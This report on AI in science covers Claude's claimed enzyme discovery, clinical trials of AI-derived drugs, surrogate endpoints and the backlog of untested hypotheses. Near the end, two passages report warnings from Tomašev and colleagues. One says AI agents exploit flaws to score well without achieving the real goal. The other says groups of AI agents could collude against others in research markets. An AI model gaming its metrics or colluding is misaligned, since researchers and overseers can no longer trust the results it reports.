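On 23 September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One agent noticed a pattern of repeated DNA near a known enzyme. It did so by eye, without a program designed to look for repeats, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026).

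Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, as a strange set of repeats. That resemblance made the announcement exciting, but it doesn't show that the system does anything like what CRISPR does. Anyone with the sequences can easily check that the repeats are there, with hardly any room for error. Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown, and only laboratory experiments can determine it.

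Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had already found this pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic's system had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

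If both are right, two groups found the same pattern independently. That makes the pattern more likely to be real and worth studying, but it also means that Claude was not first. If information did leak, the second finding adds nothing to the first. Penadés raised the same worry about his computer. As more scientists discuss unpublished work with AI models, it will get harder to show that a model's prediction was blind, and outsiders cannot easily verify a company's denial.

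### The word "validated"

People in this field use "validated" for very different results. For Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs and Robin's ripasudil, it means cells in a dish responded as hoped, which is a surrogate measure. Macular degeneration develops over years in the eyes of old people, while Robin's main test measured swallowing by a cell line over a few hours. Enough of the drug would also have to reach the back of the eye, and glaucoma drops such as ripasudil are designed to act at the front. The *Robin* paper's summary nevertheless says that its team identified "a novel treatment" for the disease. The FutureHouse team, like Google's, told *Nature* that its candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

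Most of these results also come from one laboratory each, often working with the system's developers. Testing a second type of cell, as the *Nature* version of the Robin study did, guards against a quirk of the first type but not against a mistake the team makes every time. In the cancer biology project, other laboratories repeated experiments from well-regarded papers, and fewer than half of the positive effects held up. The bacterial case is stronger in this respect because the scientists had done their experiments before the system made its prediction.

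Unpublished failures also make published successes harder to interpret. If 60 research groups each test one idea from an AI scientist and all 60 ideas are wrong, about three groups will still get a positive result at the 5% threshold, and three successes are enough for an impressive paper. Nothing suggests that this happened with Co-Scientist, but ruling it out requires knowing how many groups tried it. According to Clinical Laboratory International, both teams want AI systems to have better access to negative results, which the teams could help provide by publishing their own.

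Novelty makes the problem worse, because people prize new ideas most and new ideas are less likely to be right. For example, a drug with good support in the literature might have a 30% prior probability of working, while one that nobody had considered before might have a prior of 2%. If both pass the same test, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, the first has about an 87% chance of being a true finding and the second only about 25%. A surprising idea can therefore remain probably wrong after passing a test that would validate a familiar one.

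An idea that experts rate as novel may still be false. When Google asked scientists to rate Co-Scientist's output on 11 research goals, it scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, but these scores were opinions about proposals, not experimental evidence for them. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 AI research systems they examined reported any method for checking even whether an idea was new.

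Some claims are much easier to validate because a test can measure the claimed result directly. Anthropic has also used Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. The companies measured binding itself rather than a surrogate, though the tests took weeks. For comparison, Anthropic said that 10% to 15% of designs typically work in this field.

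## Clinical trials of drugs discovered with AI

A small protein that binds to its target in a test tube, or a drug that changes cells in a dish, may still not help a patient. Regulators approve a drug only after trials in people, which take years and which most drugs fail. Several drugs that companies credit to AI have entered these trials, and a few have reached the last stage, but none has been approved yet.

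### The three phases

In Phase 1, researchers give a drug to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, and raise the dose in steps to see how much they can tolerate. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase 3 repeats that test in a group large enough to measure the benefit reliably and reveal less common harms. The later trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors who got which.

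| Phase | Main question | Usual size | Usual length | Average cost | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can people tolerate the drug? | 20 to 100 people | Several months | $4 million | About 50% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | Months to two years | $13 million | About 40% |
| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | $20 million, often far more | About 60% |

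The costs and the first two pass rates come from Santoro (2026), an opinion article on investment in AI drug companies. Regulators reject some drugs that pass Phase 3, so about half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 reach the market. "Passing" a phase generally means the company went on to the next one. But a company can stop because it has run out of money, or continue despite weak results because it has no other drug.

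### From a target to a molecule

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the best-known test of AI in drug discovery, because software helped choose both the drug and its target. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. According to PharmaVoice, patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs.

Saintsing, in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, describes how the company found the drug. The program PandaOmics searched data on gene activity and proteins for causes of scarring that several organs share, and picked out the enzyme TNIK. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules that might block TNIK and filtered them for effectiveness, safety and ease of manufacture. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with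 one part of the enzyme and fill a deep pocket next to that part.

Rentosertib reduced scarring in laboratory models of the disease, and healthy volunteers tolerated it in Phase 1. Insilico says it took about 18 months and $2.6 million to get from a target to a drug candidate. Santoro says the same work traditionally takes four to six years.

### What 71 patients can show

The Phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and treated them for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to check safety. The table uses figures from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

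| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 | 7 |

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (interval −116.1 to 75.6). Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reports that the benefit increased with the dose. Existing drugs mostly slow the loss of lung capacity, so the increase attracted a lot of attention.

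The confidence interval for the 60 mg group excludes zero, but the drug's estimated effect is the difference between that group's average and the placebo group's, about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives that difference a confidence interval from about −10 to 245 ml, so the drug might have had a large effect or none. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three doses, and looking at the best of several results tends to overstate the effect a little.

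If the true benefit over 12 weeks were 50 ml, about twice that of the existing drug nintedanib, a trial with groups of this size would have only about a 13% chance of showing a significant difference. The observed difference would have to be at least 120 ml to be significant. Detecting a 50 ml benefit reliably would take about 200 patients per group.

Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose finished treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib. If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average for those who finished would be too favourable.

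The trial is also a limited test of safety. If a dose causes a serious side effect in one patient in 20, there is a 40% chance that none of 18 patients will have it.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the trial, pointed out to Saintsing that rentosertib gave no extra benefit to patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the other established drug. He wanted an explanation for this before a larger trial went ahead. Buntz reports that patients taking neither drug improved by 187.8 ml, but that subgroup was even smaller. Cruwys also noted that Insilico had used much the same datasets and laboratory models as the rest of the industry, whose candidates for this disease have mostly failed in later trials.

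The Phase 2a results justified a larger trial but did not give a reliable estimate of how well the drug works. The researchers called for longer trials with more patients from more countries. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a similar 12-week trial of 60 patients in the United States, which would at least repeat the test in a different population.

### Three to four more years

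Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose on 9 September. The trial is in China and lasts 52 weeks, the usual period for measuring the change in FVC in Phase 3 trials for this disease. Even if all goes well, approval will probably take another three to four years, until 2029 or 2030, and many people who had the disease when the trial began will die before then.

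Most of this delay comes from steps that faster molecule design does not shorten. Doctors have to find and enrol the patients, each patient needs a year of treatment, and a regulator then has to review the results. Santoro puts drug development as a whole at 10 to 15 years. Cutting the early work to 18 months, from four to six years, saves years but leaves most of the wait. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that development times across the industry grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade.

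Delay also limits what AI developers can learn from a trial. Insilico began looking for rentosertib's target around 2019, so the software that chose it will be about ten years old when the Phase 3 results arrive. If the drug fails, the company will have one more negative example to learn from, whereas a weather model gets thousands of corrections a week. Running many trials at once produces more results per year, but each trial still takes just as long.

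Even a large trial can give an unclear answer. In October 2026 the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb announced Phase 3 results for admilparant, another drug for the same disease. Johnson (2026) reports in *ALOFT-IPF* that about 1,255 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The lower dose had a significant effect on FVC, but the higher one did not. Chance could easily explain this. If both doses worked equally well and the trial had 80% power for each, exactly one of them would reach significance nearly a quarter of the time, even allowing for the placebo group they shared. The announcement gave no effect sizes, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the doses' effects differed.

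### Success rates for the whole group

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) gave the first estimate of how often AI-discovered drugs succeed in general. Of about two dozen drugs from companies built around AI, between 80% and 90% had passed Phase 1, compared with the usual rate of about half. The success rate in Phase 2 was about 40%, which is typical. This rate is uncertain because even fewer drugs had reached Phase 2. With ten drugs, for example, a rate of 40% has a confidence interval from about 17% to 69%.

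Roland gives newer figures from IQVIA, a company that sells data and research services to the drug industry. Over the latest three years, 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for other programmes at similar companies. Their Phase 2 rate was similar to that of the others, and too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse. This is a fairer comparison than one with the industry average, because small companies may run their trials differently from large ones. The sample was still small, because IQVIA counted only programmes where it could verify that AI had played a part.

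Roland argues that AI isn't simply getting weak drugs through Phase 1, because the Phase 2 success rate would then have dropped. The argument is good in principle, since more drugs pass Phase 2 if more enter it and the same share succeed. But with so few programmes, a drop from 40% to 30% would be easy to miss.

Multiplying the success rates of the phases shows how much a higher success rate in Phase 1 helps. The table starts with 100 drugs, assumes that half of those entering Phase 3 reach the market, and uses Santoro's average costs.

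| Scenario | Pass Phase 1 | Fail in Phase 2 | Reach the market | Trial cost per marketed drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 50 | 30 | 10 | $145 million |
| Phase 1 rate of 75% | 75 | 45 | 15 | $132 million |
| Phase 1 rate of 85% | 85 | 51 | 17 | $129 million |
| Usual Phase 1 rate, Phase 2 rate of 68% | 50 | 16 | 17 | $102 million |

A Phase 1 rate of 85% raises the number of marketed drugs by 70%, which is a large gain for patients if it is real. But it lowers the trial cost of each drug by only 11%, because more drugs go on to fail in the more expensive Phase 2. If Phase 2 improved enough to produce the same 17 drugs, the cost would fall by 30%. (These costs leave out laboratory work and the cost of tying up money for years, so they are far below the $2.6 billion that people often quote for a new drug.)

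*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports on a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited" and points to the same obstacle in Phase 2.

### A good molecule for the wrong target

A drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the theory of the disease is wrong. A bad molecule may be toxic, break down too quickly or never reach the right organ, and many of these problems show up in Phase 1. Santoro argues that AI is good at avoiding them because they depend mostly on chemistry and physics, where the rules are known and data is plentiful. A protein's structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein will change the course of a disease. That depends on biology nobody fully understands, and researchers usually find out in Phase 2.

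Verge Genomics, an American company, ran a trial that separates the two kinds of failure unusually well. Its software found a drug called VRG50635 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The drug blocks an enzyme called PIKfyve. In the first trial people tolerated it well, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and Verge's chief medical officer said the results supported the company's approach to finding targets. The results could hardly support that approach, because people can tolerate a drug even if acting on its target does nothing for the disease.

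Cadavid, Scannevin and colleagues (2026) describe the next trial in *Top Line Results of the Phase 1b, Open-label, Multiple Ascending Dose*. They tracked patients for eight weeks without treatment, then gave the drug to 50 of them in rising doses. In the 11 patients whose spinal fluid was tested, the fluid contained more of the drug than is needed to block 90% of the enzyme's activity. Blood tests also showed that the drug was having its intended chemical effect. But the patients got worse about as quickly as they had before treatment, and those with more of the drug in their bodies did no better.

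Fierce Biotech's *Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate* reports that the company's ALS drug failed a preplanned efficacy analysis and that the company abandoned it. The drug had reached the brain and blocked PIKfyve, so the most likely explanation is that blocking PIKfyve does not slow ALS. As usual with a failed prediction, other explanations are possible. Treatment may have started too late in the disease, and about a third of the patients stopped before reaching the middle dose. The trial had no placebo group, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

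This would count as a Phase 1 failure in the success-rate tables, although the drug failed for a reason more typical of Phase 2. The boundary between the phases is blurry, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a difference of a few percentage points.

The American company Recursion tested REC-994, its drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. Patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy* describes the drug as largely safe but reports no improvement in outcomes rated by patients or doctors. Recursion (2025) nevertheless pointed in February to "promising signals" at the higher dose, in the size of lesions on brain scans and in a measure of disability, including among patients with lesions in the brainstem.

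In an extension of the trial, everyone took the drug, including the patients who had been on the placebo. This served as a small replication, since the patients who switched should have improved in the same way if the drug worked. Alliance to Cure's *Recursion's REC-994* (2025) includes the company's statement that those patients did not improve, and that the trends faded in the other patients too. According to Global Genes, the patients who switched were indistinguishable from untreated people with the disease. Recursion stopped developing the drug in May 2025.

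Regression to the mean would produce that pattern after a search through several outcomes, two doses and a subgroup. Here the company kept the trial going long enough to find out.

Other drugs from AI companies have failed. Buntz mentions a cancer drug from Exscientia and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI. Conventional drugs fail in Phase 2 about as often, so these failures don't mean that AI chooses targets worse than people do.

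### Does zasocitinib count?

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a Phase 3 trial, 35% of patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those who took Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is giving zasocitinib a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027.

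If the FDA approves the drug, many people will call it the first AI-discovered drug on the market. BioSpace already describes it as designed with AI, and Graham Heap, a Takeda executive, told Dermatology Times that AI had let the researchers design and screen far more compounds.

In Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, the software company Schrödinger gives a different account, in which it and its partner Nimbus Therapeutics relied mainly on a physics-based method called free energy perturbation. To compare two similar molecules, a program simulates gradually changing one into the other and calculates from the forces between atoms which would bind more tightly. Machine learning instead finds patterns in examples. The team used free energy perturbation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, which it says would have taken over five years in a laboratory.

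People also chose the target, TYK2, in 2011 because genetic studies had already linked it to immune diseases. The team first aimed at the enzyme's active site, which is nearly identical in three related enzymes, so a drug that blocks it can easily cause side effects. Then Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes Sotyktu, published evidence that a drug could block TYK2 at a different site. The team switched to that site and designed zasocitinib, which later beat Sotyktu.

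Asking which part of the work the software did resolves much of this dispute. Roland divides AI programmes by whether AI found the target, designed the molecule or picked the disease to treat. Under that scheme, zasocitinib is evidence that computers can design an excellent molecule for a target that people already understand, whether or not anyone calls the method AI. It provides hardly any evidence that AI can find new targets, which rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will test.

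Whether a drug is labelled as discovered with AI affects the statistics, because with so few drugs in Phase 3, one success could make the AI pass rate look very high. Anyone who counts zasocitinib should also count the failures of other drugs designed by simulation, including those that nobody called AI at the time. Primack and Rychlewski mention another borderline case, a Phase 3 cancer trial by Merck and Moderna in which AI selects the targets in each patient's tumour.

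### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can shorten the wait by judging a drug on a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcomes that matter most to patients. FVC, for example, is used in place of longer survival and easier breathing.

The FDA approved nintedanib in 2014 largely because of its effect on FVC. Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues (2016), in *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib*, note that 52 weeks of treatment reduced the decline in FVC in the drug's Phase 3 trials. The difference was about 110 ml a year. Fewer patients died on nintedanib (5.5%) than on placebo (7.8%), but with roughly 1,060 patients, that difference could have been chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trials would have needed about 1,800 patients in each group. Because the disease is fairly rare, recruiting that many patients could have delayed the drug by years.

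Relying on a surrogate leaves some doubt about what a drug does for patients, but less if a drug that improves the surrogate also improves something patients notice. *Pirfenidone for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* pooled trials of the other established drug and found that patients taking it had a 37% lower risk of losing more than 10% of their FVC. They were also about a quarter less likely to have a decline in how far they could walk in six minutes.

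A drug can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave flecainide and encainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later randomised trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

Verge's ALS trial of VRG50635 shows another way a surrogate measure can mislead. Damaged nerve cells release a protein called neurofilament light, and ALS researchers use its level in the blood as a sign of how fast the disease is progressing. The level rose sharply when patients started taking the drug, but their symptoms did not worsen any faster. Cadavid and colleagues think the drug made living cells release more of the protein. A drug that made living cells release less of it could look beneficial even if it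 did not slow the disease.

A surrogate that works for one drug may therefore not work for another that has a different mechanism. This matters especially for AI-discovered drugs, because a new target often means a new mechanism. The risk is probably lower for FVC than for a protein in the blood, since loss of lung capacity is part of the disease itself. But even if rentosertib improves FVC over a year, it will take more time to learn whether the drug extends patients' lives and whether the liver problems seen in the small trial offset some of the benefit.

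## More hypotheses than laboratories can test

It will take years to find out whether rentosertib works, but an AI system can propose hundreds of other drug targets in a day. Testing was already slow before such systems existed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, points out that most scientists have plenty of ideas but many struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities.

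### Signs of a backlog

The best evidence that the problem is growing comes from a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that these researchers save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time into more research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, rounds the 41% up to "nearly half".

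Among scientists who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

Google carried out the study with the research group MIT FutureTech, and 15 of the 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. Google sells AI to scientists, so it benefits from reports of large time savings. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses reflects less well on AI, but it strengthens the case for automated laboratories, in which Google DeepMind is investing. The scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble that his team did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses.

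The survey doesn't show that AI caused the backlog. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that only about 7% of scientists' research requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026 were for ideas and hypotheses, compared with more than 35% for reading and more than 30% for writing. But one request can return fifty hypotheses, and time saved on reading and writing also lets scientists develop more ideas of their own. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate when exploring new directions, but usually start with their own ideas when developing a specific research question.

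In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman explains why faster thinking alone saves little time. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The calculation assumes the experiments stay the same, so the saving would be larger if AI led scientists to better hypotheses, and could disappear if it led them to worse ones.

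### When fewer hypotheses are true

In the earlier example, 10% of the 1,000 hypotheses were true. Suppose that this share falls to 1%, or ten hypotheses, because hypotheses have become easier to generate. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, the first round of tests gives 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so a positive result is right only about 14% of the time. If the laboratory repeats the positive tests with new data, about 6 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 false ones pass again. A hypothesis that passes both rounds is about 72% likely to be true.

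A laboratory that runs 50 tests a month needs 20 months to test 1,000 hypotheses once, but little more than one month for the replications. It spends most of its time testing false hypotheses once, so skipping replication would save very little time.

In the table, a confirmed finding is a true hypothesis that passes both tests, and the number of tests includes the second round.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Probability of being true after one positive test | After two | Tests per confirmed finding | Time at 50 tests a month |
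|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 18 | 11 days |
| 3% | 33% | 89% | 56 | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 165 | 3 months |

A ranking that raised the share of true hypotheses among those tested from 1% to 3% would help about as much as tripling the laboratory's capacity. The benefit lasts only until the laboratory has tested the top of the list. If 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and the 100 top-ranked ones include three of them, the other 900 include seven, or 0.8%.

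Extra hypotheses do no harm if people can tell which ones to ignore. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a month. It has 100, ten of them true, and an AI system adds 900 false ones. The laboratory could still test its original 100 in two months. It needs 20 months only if it has mixed the two lists and can't separate them.

A ranking can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a judge scores every hypothesis, and the scores of true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of the same width. If a true hypothesis outscores a false one 70% of the time, the share of true hypotheses in the top tenth of the list will be about three times the share in the whole list. At 60%, it will be about 1.8 times. In the better of the first two rounds of replication forecasts described earlier, the median model reached 66%, though those forecasts were about published claims, which had already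 passed at least one test.

### AI as a judge of hypotheses

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how well AI judges research ideas. The researchers took scientific puzzles from recent preprints, had 26 language models propose hypotheses about them, and invited the scientists who had written the preprints to rate the hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. They scored hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated how willing they were to pursue each one.

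The researchers then gave AI judges the same instructions. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The main problem was that the judges rated almost everything as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Telling the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped. When the judges compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question could change their preferences.

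The judges also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the preprint authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists' ratings showed no such preference. A laboratory that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the most original ideas from a mixed list would tend to rank its own scientists' ideas at the bottom.

Training a model on the scientists' ratings helped. Bao and colleagues did this with a fairly small model, which then agreed with the scientists 67% of the time on which of two biology hypotheses was more likely to be true. The paper compares this with the 61% agreement between reviewers of conference papers, but reviewing is a different task, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses better than people do.

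A model can also agree with experts more often than it is right. If experts picked the true hypothesis in 70% of pairs, and a model agreed with them 67% of the time whether or not they were right, the model would pick the true one in only about 57% of pairs. The top tenth of its list would then contain about 1.5 times the usual share of true hypotheses, instead of three times. Nobody knows how accurate the scientists were, because the study did not test the hypotheses. They tended to think a hypothesis more probable if it resembled their own work, which could reflect their knowledge of the subject or a bias towards familiar ideas. They also knew that AI had written the hypotheses. The models used as judges were from 2025, and newer ones may well outperform them.

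In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested newer models on proposals for AI safety research. They collected 92 pairs of proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test used only their strong preferences. In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

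With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%, so Fable 5 may have been little better than guessing. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had tried hard enough. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues built the test because automating safety research would require models to do well at tasks whose results are hard to verify. Because of that difficulty, they had to score the models against expert preferences instead of the proposals' results.

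### Choosing the next experiment

A laboratory with a sensible list of hypotheses still has to decide which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turned 20 such decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects into a test for AI agents. An agent received the records that existed when the laboratory made its decision and had to commit to a next step. Each answer had to meet 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

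The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The five agents together met 47% of the criteria that asked them to identify something, such as what a measurement showed, but only 21% of those that asked them to choose or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to run first.

One task involved four compounds that kill cells. One strongly activated a signalling pathway early on, but no experiment had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this but ranked it second. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish causation from correlation, it met 15 of the 20 criteria instead of 4. Similar hints changed its main decision on all four other tasks where the researchers tried them.

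Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The hints are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the people who wrote them knew what the agent had missed. But the advice about causes and bystanders is general enough to include in any prompt, so some of the gap may be easy to close.

The 41% is also not an estimate of how often agents choose well in ordinary laboratory work. Gamow Labs, the researchers' company, is looking for partners to use its data, and it reworked tasks that a model solved too easily. An agent would also lose points for proposing a better experiment than the one the laboratory chose.

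### Information per dollar

One proposed remedy is to choose the tests that teach us the most for their cost. Mathematicians measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in bits:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is true. The uncertainty is one bit when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The expected information from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, a test provides about 0.03 bits if the hypothesis has a 1% prior probability, 0.21 bits at 10% and 0.48 bits at 50%.

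If a test of the 10% hypothesis costs $1,000 and a test of the 50% hypothesis costs $5,000, the first test provides 0.21 bits of information per $1,000 and the second only about 0.10. A laboratory that ranks tests by information per dollar would run the cheaper one first, even though its result is easier to guess. In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) proposes a broader version in which software chooses the hypothesis and the method of testing it together, based on scientific value, reliability and cost.

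The calculation needs a prior probability for every hypothesis, and AI judges so far estimate these poorly. It also ignores importance. A hypothesis with a 1% chance of curing a disease may be more worth testing than one with an even chance of explaining a minor side effect. Codreanu told Gamble that he was optimistic about scoring hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but the hard part is deciding how to weigh these criteria. About half the scientists in his survey said AI was already encouraging safer projects in their own work, and a rule that rewarded information per dollar could push them further toward such projects.

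### Markets for laboratory time

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents and human researchers trade for laboratory time, money and data. Grant committees and peer reviewers now allocate much of this, and Tomašev and colleagues doubt that such institutions can keep up with AI agents. An agent that had to pay for each test would have reason to consider whether the result was worth the price.

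A market price can only combine knowledge that traders already have. In SCORE, human traders predicted replications fairly well, while a market of bots could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. A market of AI scientists might have the same weakness. Its agents could also neglect research that benefits everyone but earns no one a profit, and groups of them could collude against the rest. Tomašev and colleagues recognise both dangers and want people to design the market deliberately instead of letting it emerge.

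### More laboratories

Building more laboratories would help even if nobody could rank hypotheses. A laboratory that went from 50 tests a month to 500 would test the 1,000 hypotheses in two months and produce ten times as many confirmed findings in that time. Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for automated facilities and rent out bench space in public research facilities, and notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network.

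How far laboratories can scale up testing depends on the experiment. Ding cites a project that produced about 776,000 measurements of protein stability, all under the same conditions. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Cells also take the same time to grow whether a person or a robot looks after them. The A-Lab dispute showed that people may still have to check what the robots have made.

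Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing each approved drug doubled roughly every nine years over a long period. Clinical trials also need human volunteers, whom robots cannot replace. If AI leads to more personalised treatments, each one will suit fewer patients, which will make it harder to recruit enough people for a trial.

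### Simulation as a filter

Simulations can reduce the number of tests laboratories need to run by removing weak hypotheses first. Suppose a simulation passes 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If ten of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, it would pass 8 true and 198 false ones. The share of true hypotheses would rise from 1% to almost 4%, and the laboratory could test all 206 in about four months. However, the simulation would also reject two true hypotheses, which would then go untested.

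This works only if the simulation's errors are unrelated to how the AI system generated its hypotheses. If the system had used the same simulation to refine its ideas, 80% of the false ones might pass too, and the share would stay at 1%. Something like this can happen in protein design, where programs use structure predictors both to create candidates and to filter them. Ding reports that when the developers of one such program, BindCraft, used AlphaFold 3 to screen its designs, a substantial proportion of the positive predictions were false. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws that let them score well without achieving the real goal. They recommend using simulations to filter hypotheses but not to replace experiments.

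### Could better hypotheses shrink the backlog?

More optimistically, AI could reduce the number of tests needed by proposing hypotheses that are more often true. Google DeepMind cites the liver fibrosis project as an encouraging example in its essay, but as noted earlier, five suggestions are far too few to show that Co-Scientist chose better than Gary Peltz.

Ding cites a comparison from materials chemistry in which AI had a smaller advantage. Researchers trained a model on old records of chemical reactions, including failed ones. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions human experts chose. The model halved the failure rate, but a chemist following its advice would need only about 12% fewer attempts per success, because the experts' choices already worked most of the time.

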